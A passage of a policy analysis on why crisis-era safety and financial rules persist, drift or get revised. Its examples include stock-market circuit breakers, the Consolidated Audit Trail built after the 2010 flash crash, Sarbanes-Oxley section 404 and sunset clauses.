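The Chinese rule also had the same flaws that American regulators had identified in 1998. Its triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market. The two triggers that stopped trading in New York in 1997 were less than three points apart, and the second also closed the market. The first two American triggers are now six points apart, and only the third closes the market. A 5 percent fall was also much more common in China, where the index had fallen that far on several days in 2015.

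In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC suggested raising the first American trigger from a 7 percent decline to 10 percent because of China's experience with circuit breakers. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group rejected the idea after the 2020 halts, and the one person who belonged to both groups agreed with the rejection.

### Why the exchanges could learn from their mistakes

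When a circuit breaker's trigger is badly set, evidence of the problem appears quickly. Exchanges record prices to the second, so investigators can see when selling sped up and how trading resumed. Unnecessary halts hurt large trading firms, among others, and these firms know whom to complain to. In both countries, the exchanges and regulators could then change the rule without new legislation.

Between 1988 and 1997, anyone could have worked out from published index levels that the 250-point trigger was getting stricter, and regulators had the power to approve a new one. But the exchanges acted slowly until the rule caused a damaging halt. China's regulators saw evidence of a problem on their rule's first day and suspended it on the fourth. The Chinese rule was worse than the American one, but it did less lasting damage because it failed so soon.

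### Trading through the night

The market-wide triggers have not changed in 2025 or 2026. The exchanges still test the system, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminded certain firms in April that they must take part in at least one test a year. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the separate price limits for individual shares, which exchanges introduced after the flash crash.

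The main change is that some exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, but the 7 and 13 percent triggers operate only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price limits for individual shares from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a share cannot normally trade more than 20 percent below the lower of two recent prices or 20 percent above the higher one. Reaching a limit does not automatically stop trading, but the share's listing exchange can halt it for the rest of the night.

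The exchanges took the 20 percent figure from private trading venues that already operate overnight. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), they acknowledge that the limits might sometimes keep prices from adjusting to real news. They already plan to propose a replacement after collecting data on overnight trading.

The temporary rule also brings back fixed amounts. For a share that closes at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 from the reference price. This gives cheap shares some room to move, but $3 is more than 20 percent of any price below $15. A $5 share could fall 60 percent, to $2, before reaching the limit.

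## The database of US share trades built after the 2010 flash crash

In 1988 the Brady task force asked for systems to monitor trading across markets, but American regulators still had nothing adequate on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They took almost five months to publish a full explanation. In the meantime the SEC proposed a single database of orders to buy and sell shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'* reports that officials expected it to be fully working in about three years. The exchanges finished it in 2024, and in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over.

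### The crash, and why it was hard to reconstruct

Worries about European debt had been pushing prices down all day. The sudden fall that afternoon, known as the flash crash, developed in four steps:

1. At about 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth more than $4 billion. Its computer program aimed to account for 9 percent of trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, so volume rose and the program sold faster.
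2. Buyers of futures became scarce. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, as they had in 1987, and the fall spread to the stock market.
3. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices then began to recover.
4. In the stock market, many firms that normally stand ready to buy had withdrawn. Some orders to sell at any price reached "stub quotes", token bids of as little as a cent that the firms never expected anyone to accept.

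About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but a few of the others traded for one cent. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices that differed from the 2:40 price by 60 percent or more. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a member of the CFTC (the futures regulator), said the final staff report had found "no one culprit".

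By the time the preliminary report came out on 18 May, the CFTC's staff had noticed an account that only sold. They could find it quickly because the index futures trade on one exchange. But shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, and more than 19 billion changed hands on the day of the crash. The staff complained that data collection was "neither standardized nor fully automated", although trading took place in microseconds. They still had six working hypotheses and could not completely rule out a typing error or computer hacking. The final report followed on 30 September.

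### A proposal before the explanation

The SEC (2010) proposed the database on 26 May, 20 days after the crash and four months before the final report. Officials probably did not design it from scratch in 20 days. A legal settlement in 1996 had already forced the organisation now called FINRA, which oversees American brokers, to build an audit trail for Nasdaq shares, and another settlement in 2000 had led to one for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that combining such records was slow and prone to error. The crash gave the SEC a vivid reason to fix this old problem, and existing law let it act without waiting for Congress.

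The final report traced the first shock to futures, which the SEC does not regulate. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, called the proposed database a "first step" and wanted to add other products later, but the SEC has never done so, and the database still covers only shares and options. It could have helped investigators reconstruct the stock market's part of the crash much faster, but not the futures sale that came first. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Sarao had spoofed the futures market on the day of the crash and later pleaded guilty, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

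The proposal also required firms to report in real time. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* quotes an analyst who found that live monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning of the worst falls in some shares. FINRA argued that the SEC had "significantly overvalued the regulatory benefits" of real-time reports, and that corrected data would be more reliable. The rule the SEC adopted in July 2012 gave firms until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report, so regulators can use the database to help explain a crash but not to detect one as it starts.

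### Following one order

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker reports when it received the order. If it sends an order for 300 shares to one exchange and 200 to another, it reports both, and each exchange reports the order it received. Further reports record any change, cancellation or trade. The central computer uses the identifying numbers on these reports to link them in a "daisy chain" from the first instruction to the last trade. A separate code for the investor lets regulators find the same person's orders at other brokers.

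The SEC's Rule 613 specified much of what the database must contain but left the exchanges and FINRA to design it. They own equal shares of the company that operates it, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), and a FINRA subsidiary runs the system for them. Brokers must report to the database but have no stake in the company.

The exchanges and FINRA paid for the early work. Under a fee model that the SEC approved in 2023, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third of the charge on a trade. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) gives the brokers' rate for May to December 2026 as $0.000001 per share, or one dollar for every million shares.

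### Late, and more expensive than planned

| Stage | Timetable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, May 2010 | Full operation in about three years | $4 billion to build and $2.1 billion a year, for the whole industry |
| Rule, July 2012 | Exchanges to submit a plan within 270 days | No new total; the exchanges had to supply estimates with their plan |
| Approved plan, November 2016 | Exchanges to report within one year, large brokers within two and small brokers within three | $2.4 billion to build and $1.7 billion a year for the industry; about $55.8 million a year for the central system |
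| Operation, 2025 | Exchanges had declared the system complete in July 2024 | Initial budget of over $248 million for the central system |
| Operation, 2026 | Under review | Budget of about $156 million for the central system |

WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) gives the first of these estimates. The estimates in the billions include what brokers and exchanges spend on collecting and sending data, while the later budgets cover only the central system. In 2016 the central system was expected to account for about 3 percent of the total annual cost, so most of the argument about rising costs concerns a small part of what the mandate costs the industry.

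Competing exchanges first had to agree on a plan, which they filed in September 2014 after the SEC extended the deadline. The SEC took another two years to approve it. InvestmentNews' *SEC renews push for stock-tracking system to find causes of market disruptions* describes legislators' growing frustration during this period, which included another day of wild price swings in August 2015.

In January 2017 the exchanges chose Thesys Technologies to build the database. They missed that November's deadline to start reporting and began a year later with an incomplete system. In early 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, which already ran the older audit trail for shares. Brokers began reporting in June 2020. The SEC had just decided that exchanges could recover less money from brokers if the exchanges missed further deadlines, which gave them a stronger financial reason to finish.

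The central system became expensive mainly because the market produced far more data than the planners expected. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. By 2024 the system was handling 154 trillion events a year, more than ten times as many. The SEC calculates that the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The 2025 budget was only about 4.4 times the 2016 estimate, so the cost per record had probably fallen by more than half. A rule that requires firms to record every order becomes more expensive as trading grows, even if its text stays the same. Overnight trading may soon increase the volume further.

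### From explaining crashes to catching traders

Regulators now use the database mainly to look for misconduct, a purpose that was public from the start. In Financial Planning's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail*, Schapiro said in 2010 that it would help to analyse "both suspicious trading behavior and unusual market events". A legal analysis that summer, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), predicted that it would transform surveillance and enforcement. The emphasis changed because crashes are rare, while regulators look for manipulation every day.

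Spoofing shows why investigators want records of orders as well as trades. An older system, the electronic blue sheets, lets regulators request details of completed trades from brokers. It does not include cancelled orders, so it can miss most of what a spoofer does. The audit trail includes cancelled orders and shows where they were sent.

SEC staff used the database for their 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares, which was close to its original purpose. The following year, the SEC credited it with helping to expose a scheme in which an employee of a large asset manager tipped off another trader about the firm's upcoming orders. These cases show that the data can be useful, but they do not show how often investigators would have failed without it.

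The SEC did not put a dollar value on the benefits when it approved the plan in 2016. When it opened a full review in April 2026, it was still asking the public how effective the system was and how regulators used it. The operating company told the SEC that the database had substantial value to regulators. That is plausible, but the company was also asking the SEC to approve its funding. Counting cases is an imperfect measure of the benefits because some traders may behave better if they know regulators can see their orders. The SEC could still have compared how long investigations took before and after the database became available, but it has published no such comparison that would settle the matter.

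### Names, codes and warrants

The original plan required brokers to supply customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Critics objected that thieves or foreign governments could steal the financial records of millions of people from one place. The president of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The argument was stronger because the SEC had disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its database of company filings.

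The SEC answered by collecting less:

- In March 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it added the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals.
- In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal details they already held.

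These cuts greatly reduce what a thief could learn from the database, but they do less to limit the government. Regulators can still follow one investor's trades through the customer code and ask a broker for the investor's name. They have to make that request through the blue sheets or by hand, which slows investigations.

Some opponents therefore object to the collection itself. They argue that recording the trades of people who aren't suspected of anything is a warrantless search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts, and that Congress never authorised such a system. Investors made these arguments in a Texas class action, *Davidson v. Atkins*. For its authority, the SEC relies on section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets it require exchanges to act jointly in running the national market. On privacy, the government can point to Supreme Court decisions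 from the 1970s, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a bank. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply that principle to detailed records of a mobile phone's location, and opponents can argue that a complete trading history is just as revealing. In February 2026 the Texas court granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until mid-July.

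That month the American Securities Association made a new complaint about the SEC's data security, citing an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof of a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leak is evidence about how carefully the SEC handles sensitive information, but it doesn't show that the audit trail was breached.

### The court decision on funding

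The most effective legal challenge was to the system's funding. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta cancelled the SEC's 2023 approval of the fee model, which divided the fee among the two brokers and the exchange. The court objected that the SEC had not explained why exchanges should be free to pass their share on to brokers, who might then pay for everything, though it did not object to the division itself. The SEC had also left the system's actual costs out of its economic analysis.

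The court delayed the effect of its decision to give the SEC time to respond, but the operating company stopped sending invoices in November. The company warned the SEC that its owners might not lend it more money once its reserves ran out. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar fee model, with a new provision on passing costs to brokers. It also added a clause that bars the company from billing brokers after 31 March 2028. The American Securities Association and others went back to the appeals court within days.

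The sunset clause applies only to the brokers' fees. The duty to report has no expiry date, so if nobody agreed on new funding, the exchanges would still have to run the database, but at their own expense.

### The SEC's plan to take over

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already cut the central system's costs by relaxing some of its technical requirements in September 2025. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised the possibility of more limited surveillance in a letter to Atkins the following February. In April the SEC asked for comments on a wide range of changes. According to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, these included eliminating the database.

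Abolishing the database would now be difficult because it has replaced FINRA's older audit trail for shares, which FINRA shut down in September 2021. Without the database, regulators would have less information about orders than they had before the flash crash. Many firms wanted the SEC to take charge of it instead. SIFMA (2026), which represents brokers and banks, asked the SEC to fund the database first and then control it directly. In August, Atkins (2026) told the exchanges in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that his staff would draft such a plan and that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

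The SEC's proposal, published on 20 November 2026, would repeal Rule 613 and require exchanges and brokers to send substantially the same data to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would no longer help govern the system, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Firms would also have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, because investigators cannot put orders in sequence if the clocks show different times.

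The change would make one body responsible for both the system's requirements and its cost. At present the SEC decides what the system must do, the exchanges approve its budget, and brokers pay much of the cost but own no part of the system. Brokers would still have to collect and report nearly all the same information, and in 2016 that work was expected to account for most of the industry's costs. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, although the group had criticised government surveillance and the change would give the government more direct control of the records.

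The SEC can repeal its own rule, but it cannot pay for the replacement without Congress. It wants Congress to fund the system through appropriations, which would let legislators regularly review whether the database is worth its cost. If the SEC takes over in late 2027, as Atkins expects, Congress will have only a few months to agree on funding before the brokers' fees end.

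## Why these rules last, drift and resist revision

Congress or Japan's parliament wrote three of the seven mandates, and regulators or stock exchanges wrote the other four.

| Mandate | Years from event to rule | Kind of standard | Evidence at enactment | Compliance | Change of purpose | Who could revise it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container scanning | 6 | Design | No pilot results yet | Almost none | None | Congress; the Homeland Security secretary could only postpone it | Never enforced; still in the statute in 2025 |
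| Secure licences and biometric border checks | 4 for licences; entry-exit law older than the attacks | Mostly design | Good on false documents, little on feasibility | Licences 17 years late; exit checks unfinished | More emphasis on immigration and convenience | Congress; DHS could postpone the licence deadlines | Partly in force |
| Reactor equipment after Three Mile Island | 1 to 2 | Mostly design | Strong for nitrogen, weak for recombiners | Plants installed it | None | NRC | Partly withdrawn; more changes proposed |
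| Aircraft impact | 8 | Mostly performance | No estimate of benefits | Designers changed their plans | None | NRC | Expires in April 2027 unless extended |
| Japan's reactor age limit | 1 | Design (a number) | A convention, not a calculation | All eight applicants got extensions | From safety towards energy supply | Parliament | Limit kept, some shutdown years excluded |
| Circuit breakers | 1 | Design (a number) | Good on disorderly markets, none on planned halts | Full | None | Exchanges, with regulators' approval | In force; triggers changed three times |
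| Share-trade database | 2 | Mixed | Good on the need, poor on cost | Complete in 2024, years late | More emphasis on misconduct | SEC | SEC proposes to take it over |

All three statutes still have their central requirements, which are that every container be scanned, that travellers show a compliant licence and that reactors close after 60 years at most. But practice has changed through repeated postponements, a fee for travellers without the right card and a new way of counting a reactor's years. The regulators and exchanges were more willing to change the requirements themselves. Who wrote the rules may not fully explain this difference, since legislatures also tend to take up the most frightening subjects.

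### What keeps a rule in place

A politician who repeals a useless safety rule gets little credit, because few people notice it is gone, but if a disaster follows, everyone can look up who voted for repeal. In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver called the resulting caution "blame avoidance". Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. Paul Pierson, another political scientist, used the idea in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped.

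Container scanning fits this explanation well, because Congress acknowledged that the rule was unworkable and kept it anyway. Japan fits less well. Its parliament loosened the age limit on reactors only 12 years after the meltdowns, though high energy prices had given voters a reason to want the reactors running, and the government could say that the 60-year limit remained. The NRC's plan to let the aircraft rule expire doesn't fit at all, but its commissioners aren't elected and the president had ordered them to cut regulations. Fear of blame probably protects a rule best when elected politicians control it and keeping it places no visible burden on voters.

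Sunk costs explain less than one might expect. Keeping a rule does not refund what a company has spent on equipment, so the relevant cost is that of switching from now on. Pierson described this in 2000 as increasing returns, in which each step along one path makes the alternatives harder to adopt or removes them. The share-trade database is the clearest example among the seven, because it has already replaced FINRA's older audit trail. Recombiners are a clear exception, because reactor owners had already bought them and still wanted to remove them to save on maintenance. The container mandate also survived, even though hardly anyone had spent money on scanning lanes abroad.

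Rules can also create their own supporters. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) argues that laws shape politics as well as result from it, an effect known as policy feedback. A programme gives some groups money and a reason to organise, gives officials budgets and skills, and changes what the public expects. America's Social Security pensions, for example, helped turn retired people into a powerful lobby. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) applies similar reasoning to technology, arguing that a new statute leads companies to change their business models and set up compliance systems, which "develop their own constituencies".

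The seven cases only modestly support this. The company that runs the share-trade database defended the database's value while asking for funding. But the manufacturer that wanted the NRC to keep its strict standard for hydrogen monitors failed to persuade it, and no reactor designer objected significantly when the NRC moved to end the aircraft rule. Container scanning never produced enough business to support much of a lobby. A rule can also create opponents, as the database did when brokers had to help pay for it.

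Waivers have a stronger effect. The power to postpone a rule can prevent harm, as it did for seaborne imports in 2012, but it also removes most of the pressure to change the rule, so a bad rule can survive for years without anyone having to defend it. The container and licence deadlines both moved repeatedly while the statutes stayed in place. But nobody could postpone the circuit breaker that closed the market early in October 1997, and the exchanges had new triggers within six months. Japan's electricity companies had no waiver for the 60-year limit either, so they needed parliament to change the law, and it did.

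A number in a statute is hard to change, but a number in an agency's rule may last just as long if nobody pays attention to it. The exchanges kept the 250-point trigger for more than eight years, even though they could have replaced it without a new law. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes a related problem called ossification. American rulemaking now involves so many procedures, analyses and legal risks that agencies often avoid it, and their rules go out of date.

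Congress does sometimes revise its thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required closer supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), the law professor John Coffee wrote that the old threshold was probably too low and the new one might be too high. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, shortly before it failed in March 2023. Its failure lends some support to Coffee's worry, though the Federal Reserve's review also blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors.

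### Two kinds of drift

In a 2004 study of American social policy, the political scientist Jacob Hacker used "drift" in a narrow sense, to mean that a policy's effect changes because circumstances change and nobody updates the policy. For example, each year inflation reduces the value of a minimum wage fixed in dollars, and its opponents only have to block an increase. Kathleen Thelen, who studies how institutions change, and several colleagues distinguished this from conversion, in which people put an existing rule to new uses. Drift in the wider sense covers both.

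Drift and conversion have different remedies. The 250-point trigger drifted in Hacker's sense, and the exchanges fixed it by switching to percentages. Photographing children at the border is a case of conversion. Better arithmetic would not settle that argument, which is about who should approve the new use.

Hacker also stressed that drift can be deliberate, because people who benefit from an outdated policy may block updates. Nobody seems to have benefited from the outdated 250-point trigger, so neglect is the likelier explanation.

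In 2010 James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen proposed predicting how a rule will change from how easily opponents can block amendments and how much discretion officials have in applying it. When blocking is easy, they expected drift if officials have a lot of discretion. If officials have little, reformers are more likely to add new provisions alongside the old ones, which is called layering. They expected conversion when blocking is difficult and officials have a lot of discretion.

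Container scanning fits drift reasonably well, since repeal bills failed, the Secretary had wide discretion over extensions, and the rule fell into disuse. The border checks are harder to classify because Congress legislated on entry and exit eight times, which is layering, but Customs and Border Protection also put the system to new uses, which is conversion. Japan's parliament openly amended the law, so that change was neither drift nor conversion.

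### Romano and Coffee on laws written in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that the trouble begins when legislators act before anyone understands what went wrong. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, sets out the argument for financial law in four steps:

1. Voters and journalists demand action during a crisis, and a legislator who wants to be re-elected has to support something.
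2. Nobody yet knows the causes, so Congress takes existing proposals off the shelf, many of which were designed for other problems.
3. Financial firms change their behaviour in response, so even a well-informed rule soon goes out of date.
4. Repeal needs the agreement of both chambers and the president, or large majorities in both chambers, so mistakes last for years.

Romano would therefore have crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed them. By then, legislators should know more about the crisis and the law.

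Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that the greater danger is that good laws will not last. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups, such as banks, usually defeat large, scattered ones, such as investors. Only a crash makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise investors and overcome the industry's resistance. When public anger fades, the industry regains its advantage, regulators weaken the rules and Congress eventually cuts them back. Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve. On this view, an expiry date would give the industry another chance to kill a law when the public was paying least attention.

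One of Coffee's examples is the Dodd-Frank Act, which required regulators to limit pay schemes that encouraged bankers to take excessive risks, but by 2018 they had produced only drafts. Coffee also notes that the main American securities and banking laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century without major changes, while Dodd-Frank began to erode within a few years. After 2008, Europe was slower both to pass reforms and to undo them. Coffee suggests this is because no single party or election can change the policy of the whole European Union.

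Romano replies that investors are less helpless than Coffee says, because unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies are well organised and lobby constantly, while businesses often disagree with one another. Romano also accuses Coffee of inconsistency for saying that regulators can be trusted to repair flawed laws but also that they give in to industry. This contradiction is less serious than it sounds, since a regulator can fix a real mistake in one rule and give in to lobbying over another.

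Romano (2024) reported in slides that laws passed after financial crises have a significantly different regulatory impact from laws passed in calmer times. This supports the claim that Congress behaves differently in a crisis, but it does not prove that the laws are worse, because legislators also have more to repair after a crash. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* found no consistent pattern across seven major laws, which is evidence against treating panic as the main explanation.

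### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Both professors use section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal, as an example. It covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Part (a) makes managers assess these controls every year. Part (b) makes an outside auditor report on the managers' assessment, and most of the argument is about this part.

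The SEC first estimated that the internal work would cost an average of $91,000 per company, according to CFO magazine. An association of finance executives surveyed large companies three times as the first deadline approached, and Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the averages.

| First-year cost per company | Estimate, January 2004 | Estimate, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
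|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work | $0.61 million | $1.28 million | $1.34 million |
| Consultants, software and other vendors | $0.73 million | $1.04 million | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's fee for the report | $0.59 million | $0.82 million | $1.30 million |
| Total | $1.94 million | $3.14 million | $4.36 million |

The internal work cost these companies about 15 times the SEC's figure, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the SEC's figure was an average for public companies in general, while the 217 companies in the last survey had average revenues of $5 billion (Euromoney). The companies' own forecasts are better evidence for Romano. Only about a year before the work was due, they expected to pay less than half the final cost.

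The burden was heaviest for small companies. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. These fees cover the whole audit, and audits would weigh more on small companies even without section 404.

Costs then fell, and by the fourth year large companies were spending an average of $1.7 million, according to Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008). Companies had become more practised, and in 2007 the board that sets American auditing standards replaced its demanding 2004 standard with a lighter one.

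Congress and the SEC also reduced the number of companies that needed the auditor's report. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes the main exemptions:

- The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently.
- In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.
- In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenues below $100 million, as long as their publicly held shares were worth less than $700 million.

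Coffee says officials quickly cut the provision back, while Romano says it took eight years and an act of Congress to change it slightly. Their accounts differ partly because they describe different changes. The auditing board could change its own standard and did so after three years, but permanent relief for small companies needed a statute. Congress did not pass that relief until it wrote its next crisis law, the Dodd-Frank Act.

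Coffee and Romano also disagree about who made the mistake. Coffee blames the auditing board, because the Act required auditors only to report on the managers' assessment, but the 2004 standard made them audit the controls in full. Romano blames Congress for copying the provision from a 1991 law on banks without considering whether it would suit companies of every size and type. Romano's argument is stronger for small companies, since a lighter standard did not end the complaints about their costs.

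### Was the auditor's report worth the money?

Some companies had to get the auditor's report and similar ones did not, so researchers have been able to study whether section 404 made company accounts more reliable. The costs and exemptions do not show whether it did.

In a 2010 study, the finance scholar Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line. The rule made companies more conservative in reporting their earnings, which suggests it worked to some extent. But it raised audit fees sharply and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Investors apparently thought the better accounts were not worth the cost.

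A later study by the accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) suggests the opposite. They estimated that the exemption had saved small companies $388 million in audit fees. But some exempt companies failed to disclose or fix weak controls, and the researchers estimated that this lowered earnings by $719 million. The earnings estimate is less certain than the fee estimate because it depends on identifying hidden weaknesses from companies' later behaviour.

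GAO's evidence slightly favors keeping the requirement. In 2013, it found that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than others. For its 2025 report, GAO examined 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the other 44. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in such small groups, and GAO warns against applying the result to all companies. Exempt companies also tend to be smaller, which could explain some of the difference. In a separate sample, the median company paid $219,000 more in audit fees, a 13 percent increase, in the year it lost its exemption.

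Under Romano's proposal, a five- or six-year sunset would have ended section 404 in 2007 or 2008. By then Congress would have had good figures on cost but few of the studies on benefits. It would also have been reviewing the law as costs were falling and a new financial crisis was beginning.

The latest proposal is much larger than any earlier exemption. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to reduce five overlapping categories of company to two, and to raise the threshold for the larger category from $700 million in publicly held shares to $2 billion, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). About 81 percent of the American companies the SEC analysed would not need the auditor's report. The SEC can attempt this without Congress because the 2010 exemption uses the SEC's own definitions of company size.

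The law professor George Georgiev objected in a letter to the SEC that July. He supports simpler categories but doubts that Congress gave the agency authority to exempt most public companies from rules Congress wrote for them (Georgiev (2026)). If the proposal survives, section 404(b) will remain in the statute but apply to fewer than one company in five. That would be close to the erosion Coffee predicts, although it would come at least 24 years after the law passed, and the evidence on small companies could justify part of it.

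### Dodd-Frank, six months before the report

Romano wants legislators to wait for an agreed explanation of a crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act is a useful test because Congress ordered an explanation but did not wait for it. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009, with a report due in December 2010. The Treasury published its reform plan in June 2009, and the Act became law six months before the commission reported.

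Congress knew too little to settle some questions, so it left them to regulators. Romano counts 400 rules and 87 studies required by the Act, and says regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Delegation could have given officials time to learn from the inquiry. Romano doubts that this was the purpose, because the deadlines were so unrealistic, and thinks legislators mainly wanted someone else to blame if the rules failed.

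But waiting for the inquiry would not have produced an agreed explanation. All four of its Republican members rejected the majority's conclusions, in two dissents. By the time the report came out, an election had given Republicans control of the House. Almost no Republicans had voted for Dodd-Frank, so a bill that waited for the report would probably have failed or been far weaker. Coffee's argument is the stronger one, at least for a country where one election can end the chance to pass a law.

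The Act's most criticised omission was its failure to reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government had rescued in 2008 at great expense. Ignorance didn't cause this omission either, because everyone knew about the companies' losses. Romano attributes it to their political influence and Coffee to legislators' wish to keep mortgages easy to get, and a finished report would not have changed either.

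### What happens when a law has an expiry date

Romano's main evidence for sunset clauses comes from state governments. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed laws that required legislators to review agencies and decide whether to keep them. The studies Romano cites found the reviews successful on balance. States abolished some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. But the reviews took time and money, and by 1990 many states had lost interest. Romano accepts that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Closing a minor agency is also politically easier than ending a law that people associate with a disaster.

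In 2001 Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiration date. Between December 2009 and May 2011, it renewed those two and a related power from 2004 four times without changing them.

The sunset clause gave Congress repeated chances to reconsider the three powers, but legislators made a substantial change only in 2015, after a leak had changed the debate. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of the powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The powers lapsed briefly in 2015, and Congress then renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 legislators failed to agree on another renewal, and the powers expired.

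An expiry date can also end a rule that most legislators want to keep. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security three years' authority to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from, and then renewed that authority repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who doubted the programme's value, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The authority expired on 28 July, so the department could no longer inspect about 3,200 high-risk plants or check the names of people with access to them against a list of suspected terrorists. A year later Congress had not restored the programme, although the chemical industry's main trade group supported it.

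These cases suggest that a date alone does not make anyone review the evidence. Romano anticipated this and proposed that the original law say how reviewers will judge success. She also proposed that Congress and the president appoint independent experts, with their own budget, to recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees did nothing, the recommendation would go automatically to a vote of the full chamber. That would make it harder for a committee to suppress the review, but a rule could still lapse if the two chambers disagreed.

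Dickinson and Frazier also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until certain conditions exist, such as reliable tests or an agency with enough expertise. But legislators in a hurry can easily omit or repeal these clauses. Congress put a similar provision in its 2006 container law and removed it the following year.

### Rules that nobody argues about

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes. The container and licence mandates had the most important waivers, but they were also statutes and depended on people the federal government could not easily command, so any of these features might explain the delays. Six of the seven cases are American, and three of those followed the same attacks in 2001. One administration also strongly influenced where several of the cases stood in 2026, since President Trump ordered the NRC's revision and chose the SEC chairman who wants to take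 over the share-trade database.

The sample is also biased towards rules that went wrong. The seven mandates are an even narrower group than the cases Balleisen and colleagues chose, because people have argued about all seven. Researchers can easily overlook rules that work without trouble, because these leave much less evidence than missed deadlines, which lead to audits, hearings and lawsuits.

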